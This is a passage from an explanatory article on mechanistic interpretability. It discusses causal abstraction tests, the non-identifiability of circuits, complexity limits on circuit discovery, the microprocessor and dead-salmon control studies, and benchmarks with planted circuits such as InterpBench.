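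If the state holds a + b, it now carries 4 + 5 = 9. The network adds the base value of c, which is 3, and outputs 12. If the state holds b + c instead, it carries 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the base value of a to get 13. Swaps like this are the interchange interventions described earlier.

The test works only if the researcher chooses the source input well, as these predictions for the base input (1, 2, 3) show:

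| Source input | If the state holds a + b | If it holds b + c | If it holds a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 4, 6, 9 | 13 | 16 | 15 |

Each prediction is the base total of 6 plus the amounts by which the two numbers in the pair change. The source (4, 5, 6) raises every number by 3, so all three hypotheses predict 12 and the swap cannot distinguish them. The source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes a + b from the other two, but b + c and a + c still give the same prediction because a and b both rise by 3. Only the last source gives three different predictions. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

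*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to GPT-2 small, a language model that the researchers trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They compare five hypotheses about what the model has done by a given layer. It may have added nothing yet, one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. The paper uses the task to show the problems that arise when a hypothesis only partly fits a network.

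An interchange intervention is a stricter test than a probe because it tests whether the network uses the state. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. If a probe reads a + b from a state that the network never uses, an interchange intervention on that state will leave the output unchanged, and the hypothesis will fail.

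### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Interventions can rule out explanations that observation leaves open. One of the small networks described earlier detects whether two inputs differ by subtracting the activation of a "both" neuron from that of an "at least one" neuron. A positive result means yes. Someone who watches it run on all four possible inputs could describe it as a logic circuit in eight ways. For each neuron, an activation of 1 can stand for true or false, which gives four readings. Each reading allows two rules for the final step. The network might output yes when the "at least one" neuron is on and the "both" neuron is off, or when exactly one of the two is on. These rules differ only when the "both" neuron is on and the "at least one" neuron is off, which no input produces.

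An interchange intervention can produce that combination. The researcher runs the network on (1, 1) and swaps in the "at least one" activation from (0, 0). The output is 0 − 1 = −1, which means no, so the "exactly one" rule is wrong. Four descriptions remain, and they differ only in how they assign the labels true and false.

The result is less reassuring for a network that adds a, b and c. Suppose its three hidden neurons hold a, b and c, and its output neuron adds all three in one step. A researcher who believes that the network adds a and b first can match the variable a + b to the first two neurons together, and swapping both always changes the output exactly as the hypothesis predicts. A researcher who believes that it adds b and c first can do the same with the last two neurons, and one who favours a + c can use the first and third. All three hypotheses pass every possible swap, although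 the network never adds a pair first.

A further check, comparing the neurons' states on inputs with the same sum, would expose the mistake. If the neurons held only the sum, their state would be the same for 4 and 5 as for 3 and 6, but it differs. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this check, because it allows an algorithm to ignore details that the network keeps.

Several different circuits can also reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose four neurons each switch on when at least one input is on, and an output neuron switches on when any of the four does. Any selection of one or more of these four neurons is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 working circuits. Four of these use a single neuron, and the behaviour gives no basis for choosing among them. Ablating any one of the four neurons in the full network would not change the output, so a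 researcher might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

These are cases of non-identifiability, where the evidence does not single out one explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found it throughout a set of networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Sun and Toneva summarise the finding as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits, and conclude that neither the top-down nor the bottom-up approach is identifiable. A researcher who starts from the parts may isolate any of several circuits, and one who starts from a proposed algorithm may confirm it even though a rival algorithm would also have passed the test.

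The finding assumes that researchers accept any explanation that passes the standard tests. It also comes from very small networks trained on simple logical functions, so it doesn't show how many rival explanations a language model has. A larger network contains more candidate circuits, but it also has richer behaviour to test them against.

### When the mapping can be anything

The examples so far matched each variable to particular neurons. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first recode a layer's activations with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back into activations. In a common method called distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the swaps produce the results their algorithm predicts.

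Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing new axes for the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not impose this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

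1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
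5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof relies on a layer keeping all the information about the input. The map can then put the algorithm's variable in one of the new numbers and a full record of the input in the others. A swap combines the variable from the source with the record of the base. If the two inputs differ in that variable, no ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can be built to convert it into whatever activations make the later layers output the answer the algorithm predicts. The map therefore does the difficult part of the computation, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce each possible answer.

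The second assumption is easy to break. Suppose a network that adds a, b and c has a single hidden layer of two neurons, one holding a + b and the other c. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6) give the same activations, 9 and 6, although b + c is 11 for the first and 12 for the second. No map, however flexible, can recover that difference, so the hypothesis that the network adds b and c first fails. Networks that discard information are therefore easier to identify. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input in every layer, provided that its activations are exact real numbers rather than the rounded ones computers use.

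They also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They trained a small network to take four items and output whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, so a researcher would have concluded that the equality variables were easiest to find in the early layers. With non-linear maps, that pattern disappeared, and both algorithms fitted all the layers almost perfectly. In another experiment, the maps reached perfect scores even on language models with random weights.

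A proof that a suitable map exists does not guarantee that training will find it. One algorithm, which copies the first item into an internal variable and then computes the answer in a single step, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the layers seemed to contain the necessary information.

These results matter most for the top-down route, which relies on such alignments. If the map is flexible enough, a high score is almost no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Bottom-up researchers face the same problem only at the end, if they use such a map to check the role they assigned to a circuit.

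### Circuits that take too long to find

A question about a network may have a definite answer that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks described earlier, which transformers also contain.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the case. For a network of 300 neurons, a method whose number of steps grows with the cube of the size needs about 27 million steps, which a laptop can do in moments. Trying every selection of neurons would take 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

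A large number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard, because a clever method may not need to try them all. To show that no such method is likely to exist, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, compared circuit finding with a well-known puzzle. Given a list of people and of who knows whom, is there a group of k people who all know one another? They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network, with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a group of k exists exactly when the network has a working circuit of this size:

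k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

For a group of four, the circuit has 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, along with a huge family of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The hardness results depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Adolfi and colleagues then analyzed many questions that interpretability researchers ask. In the table, a circuit is "working" if it produces the network's output without the other neurons.

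| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there a working circuit of at most u neurons, for one given input? | Intractable |
| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Intractable, and in a harder class |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | Intractable |
| Can copying at most u neurons' activations from another input produce that input's output? | Intractable |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons that overlaps every working circuit? | Intractable |
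| How many working circuits are there? | Intractable |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable |
| What is one working circuit, of any size, that fails without a particular neuron? | Tractable for one given input |

Which neurons respond to what is one of the easy questions, and answering it gives labelled parts. Most of the hard questions are about what groups of parts do together, which is much closer to how a network is organised. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits does not, in general, make these questions easy.

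Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation to the smallest circuit. One is a fast method whose answer is never more than a fixed number of neurons too large. Suppose such a method could be wrong by at most 5 neurons. Someone could join six copies of a puzzle network into one large network and run the method on that. An answer that was too large in all six copies would have at least 6 extra neurons, so at least one copy would contain an exact solution.

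The proofs also rule out a method that finds a circuit as close to the smallest size as the user likes, say within 10 or 1 per cent, in return for more computing time. This does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. The proofs also exclude fast methods that are right with high probability or in all but a few cases, again assuming widely believed conjectures.

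The last question in the table has a more modest aim and is much easier to answer. One can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, and then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and it fails without that neuron. But if the first neuron removed is essential, the circuit is the entire network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one when the effect is small, succeeds partly because it suits this easier question. The circuit it finds can work on the inputs tested, but it may not be the smallest one or work on other inputs.

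### Why trained networks might be easier

A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every case, but a fast method may still solve most of the cases people care about. The networks in the proofs were built from puzzles rather than trained. Engineers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, a generally intractable problem that asks whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that many circuit questions about a given input can be translated into satisfiability problems, so researchers could borrow the methods engineers already use. Finding the smallest circuit for all possible inputs belongs to a harder class of problems, for which the same translation is not available.

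Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks with a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often disagree about which circuit performs a task, and many of the circuits they find are unfaithful to the network. This evidence is weak because poor methods would fail in the same way on easy networks. Methods would also disagree if the network had several equally good circuits, like the one with 15. The proofs also don't rule out methods that guarantee something less than the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

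The hardness results apply mainly to the bottom-up approach, which usually begins by isolating a circuit. A top-down researcher with a good hypothesis can test it without finding the smallest circuit. But they still have to come up with the hypothesis, and Adolfi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that top-down theorising about the mind faces similar barriers.

Complete access to a network does not remove the difficulty either, because the proofs assume that the researcher can read every weight and alter every neuron. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that explaining cognition from its physical parts is likewise intractable and cannot be approximated, even with many practical obstacles removed.

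### Narrowing the explanations

One way to deal with the theorem about alignment maps is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues followed a language model with 410 million parameters as it learned to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task.

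Restricting the maps can also hide variables that the network does represent. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but it cannot turn the position around the circle into a single number. Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title. They may miss such variables if they allow only linear maps, but they can find whatever they propose if they allow any map. A restriction also would not help with the network that adds three numbers in one step, because the three rival hypotheses match variables to neurons directly, which is the simplest map of all.

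Researchers can also require an explanation to hold for new kinds of input. In the experiments with language models, flexible maps did well on test sentences that were not in the training data, but their scores fell sharply when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences. An algorithm for picking out the second person should work for any name, so the map had evidently learned something narrower. A low score counts against the map more than against the algorithm, because another map might have transferred to the new names. Testing on new kinds of input is still a good way to catch maps that perform the computation themselves, but it cannot distinguish the three orders of addition, since each predicts every swap correctly for all numbers.

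The remaining option is to stop looking for a unique explanation and ask which explanations differ in a way that matters. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if they describe exactly the same networks. The four readings of the network that detects differing inputs are equivalent by this standard, because any network that fits one of them fits the others with true and false renamed. The three orders of addition are not equivalent, because the network with one neuron for a + b and another for c fits only one of them.

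Sun and Toneva turn this idea into a test that doesn't require anyone to name the algorithm. They take two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that have no effect on the behaviour in question, on the assumption that the variants still run the same algorithm. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can convert one into the other with little error. If q is the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

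congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If the two networks run the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so q is about 0.5 and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

The method could tell apart the six programs used in the handwritten networks that check a list for the numbers 1 to 10. Programs that sort the list scored 0.43 on average against each other and 0.01 against those that count, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity. On the task about John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger.

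They also prove limits on how far two interpretations can differ. They measure the difference by asking how far any network that fits one interpretation can be from the nearest network that fits the other. In simplified form, their upper limit is

difference ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the networks that fit each interpretation can differ. κ is smaller for more detailed interpretations, and when both values are small, similar activations are good evidence that the two interpretations are close. An interpretation that consists only of "this network gives the right answers" fits every network that does, so its κ is very large and the limit is almost useless. The result also assumes that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the circuits and that a linear comparison can capture it.

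The method still has the problems of the bottom-up route, because researchers must know a circuit before they can change the parts outside it. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found. The low score between GPT-2 and Pythia is also hard to interpret, since the two families differ in training data and design as well as in their circuits. The handwritten networks provide stronger evidence, because Sun and Toneva knew in advance which algorithm each one ran.

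## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can test any reverse engineering method on a system they already understand, as Sun and Toneva did with their handwritten networks, and see whether it returns the right answer. A method that fails there deserves little trust on a brain or a language model, where nobody knows the answer. If it succeeds, researchers still have to ask how closely the known system resembles the unknown one.

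The biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, took this idea from a school mathematics teacher. He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts, knowing only that it was supposed to play music. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stopped without a long extendable metal object, and would name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that played without this object but needed one made of graphite, which it would name the Really Important Component. The two would argue until someone discovered a switch that determined which component mattered. Anyone who knew radios would probably recognise the components as two aerials and the switch as a waveband switch, and see that the findings were compatible.

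Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to fix a radio using a catalogue of its parts. He expected the catalogue to help if a part was visibly burnt, but not if the tunable parts were set wrongly, because that would change neither their appearance nor their connections. An engineer could fix the radio in either case. Lazebnik attributed the difference to engineers' standard, quantitative language for circuits, which lets them recognise familiar units, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. He did not run the experiment, so its outcome is a prediction and not evidence.

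### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real experiment of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. That team had also built a simulator that outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

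Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start of each one.

Engineering students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds them. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

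The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with cells. One type stored information, two others mostly turned a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared line. These groups reflect real differences in use, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and identifying what each group does requires prior knowledge of the chip. The wiring diagram was complete enough to simulate the processor perfectly, but no available algorithm could derive from it an account of how the processor computes.

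Next they lesioned the transistors one at a time by forcing each one permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but this doesn't affect the result. No transistor is specific to a game, but each of the 186 seemed necessary for one game and irrelevant to the other two, so a researcher might claim to have found a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Transistors make up parts such as adders, which any program can use. If only one game used a certain instruction as it started, for instance, a transistor needed for that instruction would look specific to that game.

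Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, the brief pulse with which a neuron signals. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel in *Space Invaders*. This gave tuning curves like those neuroscientists draw for cells that respond most to lines of one orientation. A few transistors spiked much more at particular levels of brightness. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The transistors' activity and the brightness probably both changed between stages of the game.

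They then recorded which of 64 transistors switched on together. Most pairs had little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch on at the same moment. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and often expect it to reveal how the cells interact, but the chip's transistors produce it while interacting in a very simple way.

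Brain researchers often record local field potentials, which are signals that combine the activity of a region. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching within small areas of the chip and smoothing the result over time. The signals looked much like those from a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal varied with its frequency according to a rough power law. Researchers often take this law as a sign that a brain keeps itself close to a tipping point. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, and their frequencies and locations reveal little about how information flows.

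Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality to try to infer from these regional signals which parts influence which. The method compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one from the past of both X and Y. If the second is better, X "Granger-causes" Y. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the registers and the chip's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. But it also reported a link between two halves of the decoder that work independently in *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*. This analysis came closer than any of the others to the chip's organisation. However, they had chosen regions that matched real functional parts, so the method did not have to discover the parts.

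Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a combination of six patterns that rise and fall over time. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the patterns with 25 signals of known purpose, some matched the processor's clock and another matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Without those signals for comparison, an investigator would have had six unlabelled curves. Knowing that the chip has a clock also does not explain how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

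### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found structure in the data but had not recovered the chip's hierarchy of functions. They did not score the results, so this conclusion depends on their own standard for a satisfying understanding. But the details support it, since several analyses were misleading as well as incomplete, and more data would not have corrected the mistaken identification of *Donkey Kong* transistors.

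Jonas and Kording partly accept the objection that starting a video game is a poor behaviour to study. It uses so many parts of the processor at once that a lesion reveals little about what any one part does. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they reply that brain researchers have the same problem, since even a simple task involves attention and several senses, and nobody can make a brain run one chosen operation. This is a good defence of the comparison with brains, but it applies less to artificial networks, because researchers can give them thousands of sentences that differ in a single name.

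Chips also differ from brains. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains work in parallel and can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so methods that fail on it are unlikely to do better on a brain. This reply is only partly convincing, because a method may depend on something that brains have and chips lack. Tuning curves, for example, make more sense if neighbouring cells do similar work. Jonas and Kording grant that brain areas may be more modular than the chip, but note that careful studies have found widely varying responses within a single area.

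The most important objection for choosing between the two routes is that nobody tested a hypothesis about the chip. An investigator who suspected that it contained adders could have looked for them, and Jonas and Kording agree that better theories would have helped. They add that the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test but hard to find, because the number of possible models of a brain is enormous. If the brain is simple, someone may guess how it works, but otherwise the guessing may never end. Their experiment therefore did not test the top-down route, but it is evidence against one version of the bottom-up route, in which researchers apply general-purpose analyses to recordings and hope that an organisation will emerge.

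### Looking where there is nothing to find

The chip had an organisation to discover, but researchers can also test a method on a system that lacks what they are looking for, to see whether they find it anyway. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis found places in the fish's brain where the signal appeared to predict what the photographs showed.

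The salmon analysis left out the standard statistical corrections for running many tests. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each one. If they accept any result that has a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, 1,000 independent tests on pure noise will give about 50 false positives.

The researchers repeated the exercise on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found some, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction would probably remove the correlations, but it does not explain the probe's success.

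Unlike a dead fish, a random network still receives the text. The word "terrible" enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it. A probe can therefore learn which scrambled vectors go with bad reviews. The information is in the vectors, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new examples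 had activated the feature. Accurate judgments indicate that the description fits the feature.

In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect when consistent structure is missing, but it often does not show whether the structure it finds comes from training or from the text.

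The features did differ in the range of words they responded to. In random models, a feature tended to respond to one word or a few, such as every occurrence of a particular name, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this range with the entropy of each feature's activation across different words, which is low when one word accounts for nearly all of the activation. Their results are therefore evidence against a popular score, but not evidence that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

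Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness into the autoencoder instead. They used real activations, mostly from the model Gemma-2-2B, but fixed some of the autoencoder's own parts at random values or kept them close to these values during training. If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned a model's features, these restricted versions should do much worse. They did nearly as well:

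| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restrictions was fairly loose, however. In the version that matched full training on descriptions, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting direction, so this version could have learned a good deal.

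### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. Before looking for an explanation, they should state which questions it has to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The possible explanations are all the subsets of the network's parts, and the error is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's. The best explanation has the lowest average error over the chosen questions.

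Researchers should then compare the result with explicit alternatives. The simplest is that the same method would have done as well on a network that had learned nothing. To test this, they give many copies of the network random weights, apply the method to each and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

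The researchers ran this test on three probes, comparing each with probes on 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. In this case the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors and clearly beat the random layers by the final layer.

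A probe that fails this test may still be reading information that the network uses. The test measures what training has added, and the result depends on which parts the researchers randomise. They can keep the word vectors, as in the geography test, or randomise a single block of layers to measure its contribution. They can also use a partly trained network to see when a capacity appears.

Beating a random network is still a low standard, because several incompatible explanations may all beat it. Further interventions on the network can help separate them. In the earlier example, any selection from the four identical neurons reproduces the behaviour. If a researcher forces any one of these neurons on while both inputs are off, the output switches on. A proposed circuit that omits that neuron predicts no change, so only the circuit with all four passes every test. In a large network, researchers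 do not know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. If they cannot separate them, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations.

A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The proposal does not prevent this, but it requires the choice to be public. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. The exemption matters for the bottom-up route because an unexpected pattern can be worth following long before anyone can say what would count as an error.

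### Planting an answer

Researchers can use random networks to catch false discoveries, but not to measure how much a method misses. For that, they need a system whose features they already know. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, adding together about 20 of them in each sample. They then gave four sparse autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

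When all the features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs captured about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 features; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them, perhaps because it allows exactly the same number of active features in every sample. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four designs captured 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. The data fitted the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly, so these failures are hard to blame on the test, and they show that an autoencoder can copy activations well using the wrong features.

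Planting a whole algorithm takes more work. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a x b" the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the transformer, a layer of neurons marks each "x", and an attention component in the next layer averages the marks. Researchers know what each part does because the compiler put it there.

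Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used compiled programs as plans for training new transformers. Training rewarded three things:

1. The network gives the right answer.
2. Replacing the state of a part in the planned circuit has the same effect as the corresponding replacement in the program.
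3. Replacing the state of any other part has no effect.

Earlier researchers had trained networks on only the first two tests. Those networks could pass both while parts outside the plan helped produce the output. Gupta and colleagues added the third test and trained their main networks until they passed every check on new inputs. The full collection has 86 transformers, including one with a simplified circuit for the sentences about John and Mary.

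They tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. A method based on gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny internal changes, also did well when it averaged them over several points. A version without the averaging needed less computation but did poorly.

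In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on 16 test networks, 15 of them from *InterpBench*, and limited each method to a circuit no larger than the planted one. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Chosen connections that were correct | Planted connections found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| Gradients, without averaging | 60% | 59% |
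| Gradients, with averaging | 58% | 58% |
| Learning which connections to keep | 50% | 47% |
| Learning which components to keep | 50% | 36% |

The planted circuit typically contains about 6 per cent of a network's connections, so all five methods did far better than chance. But each missed at least two fifths of the circuit in a typical case. Such misses lower the more common score only slightly, because it measures how often a method ranks a planted connection above one outside the circuit, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Suppose that 15 of a network's 262 connections belong to the circuit, and the top of a method's list alternates between those 15 and 15 wrong ones. The method scores about 0.97, but only about half of its first 15 choices are correct.

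A circuit can also reproduce a network's behaviour without containing the planted connections. The method that learns which connections to keep was second best at preserving behaviour across circuits of different sizes, but when its circuit was the same size as the planted one, it found fewer than half of the planted connections. Researchers who judge a circuit only by the behaviour it preserves would miss this error. Tan and colleagues also trained a network on known circuits to predict unknown ones. It found 46 per cent of the planted connections, no better than the best existing methods.

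After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether a language model could do this for 84 of the *InterpBench* networks. They gave the model the correct circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, the model recorded activations, proposed a role, wrote and ran code to test the proposal, and tried again if the results contradicted it. It then assigned the part to one of five general roles, such as combining two values, and described the task as a whole.

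The best model assigned 79 per cent of the parts to the right role, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. Another model described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly, although it may have guessed some of them from the examples alone. The models did worse when they had to state exactly what a part did, and the best scored 0.59 out of 1. Most failures came from incomplete tests or faulty code. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed. This procedure combines the two routes, since the models start from a known circuit but then propose and test roles for its parts.

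### How closely planted circuits resemble learned ones

Gupta and colleagues compared their planted networks with networks that had learned the same tasks by ordinary training. The planted networks' weights had a much more natural distribution than those of compiled networks. The researchers also removed the parts that ACDC classified as unimportant and measured how much accuracy fell. In all 11 tasks they checked, the planted networks' results were closer than the compiled networks' to those of the ordinarily trained ones. These findings are good evidence that the planted networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but they do not show that ordinary training produces the same circuits, because nobody knows what circuits the ordinarily trained networks contain.

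The planted circuits are probably easier to find. They average about two components, and the largest has ten. Each network performs only one task, so it doesn't have to pack many features into the same neurons. The third training rule also prevents other parts from influencing the answer, whereas language models often have backup components that take over when a researcher ablates the main ones. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because they duplicated the circuits of 8 others. When they tried to plant 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, so the benchmark may favour algorithms that are easy to plant.

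The planted answer is also slightly less certain than it appears. A compiled network runs its program by construction, but Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions to confirm the circuits in their trained networks. A network can pass every such test without performing the proposed steps. Gupta and colleagues' third rule excludes help from outside the circuit, but it does not guarantee that each part inside works as the program does.

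An ordinary language model has no plan to compare explanations with. Khan and colleagues also tried their procedure on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, which other researchers had already analysed. One model's explanations agreed with the earlier analysis for 8 of the circuit's 10 components, and another's agreed for 6 and partly agreed for 3. The earlier analysis may be incomplete, and it may have been in the models' training data.

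## What experiments on brains and on artificial networks can each establish

Unless someone has deliberately built a known mechanism into a system, researchers can learn how it works only by recording from it and interfering with it. Neuroscientists have done both to brains for more than a century, with much poorer access than interpretability researchers have to artificial networks.

| | Living brain | Artificial network with published weights |
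|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | Tiny in mammals | All of them |
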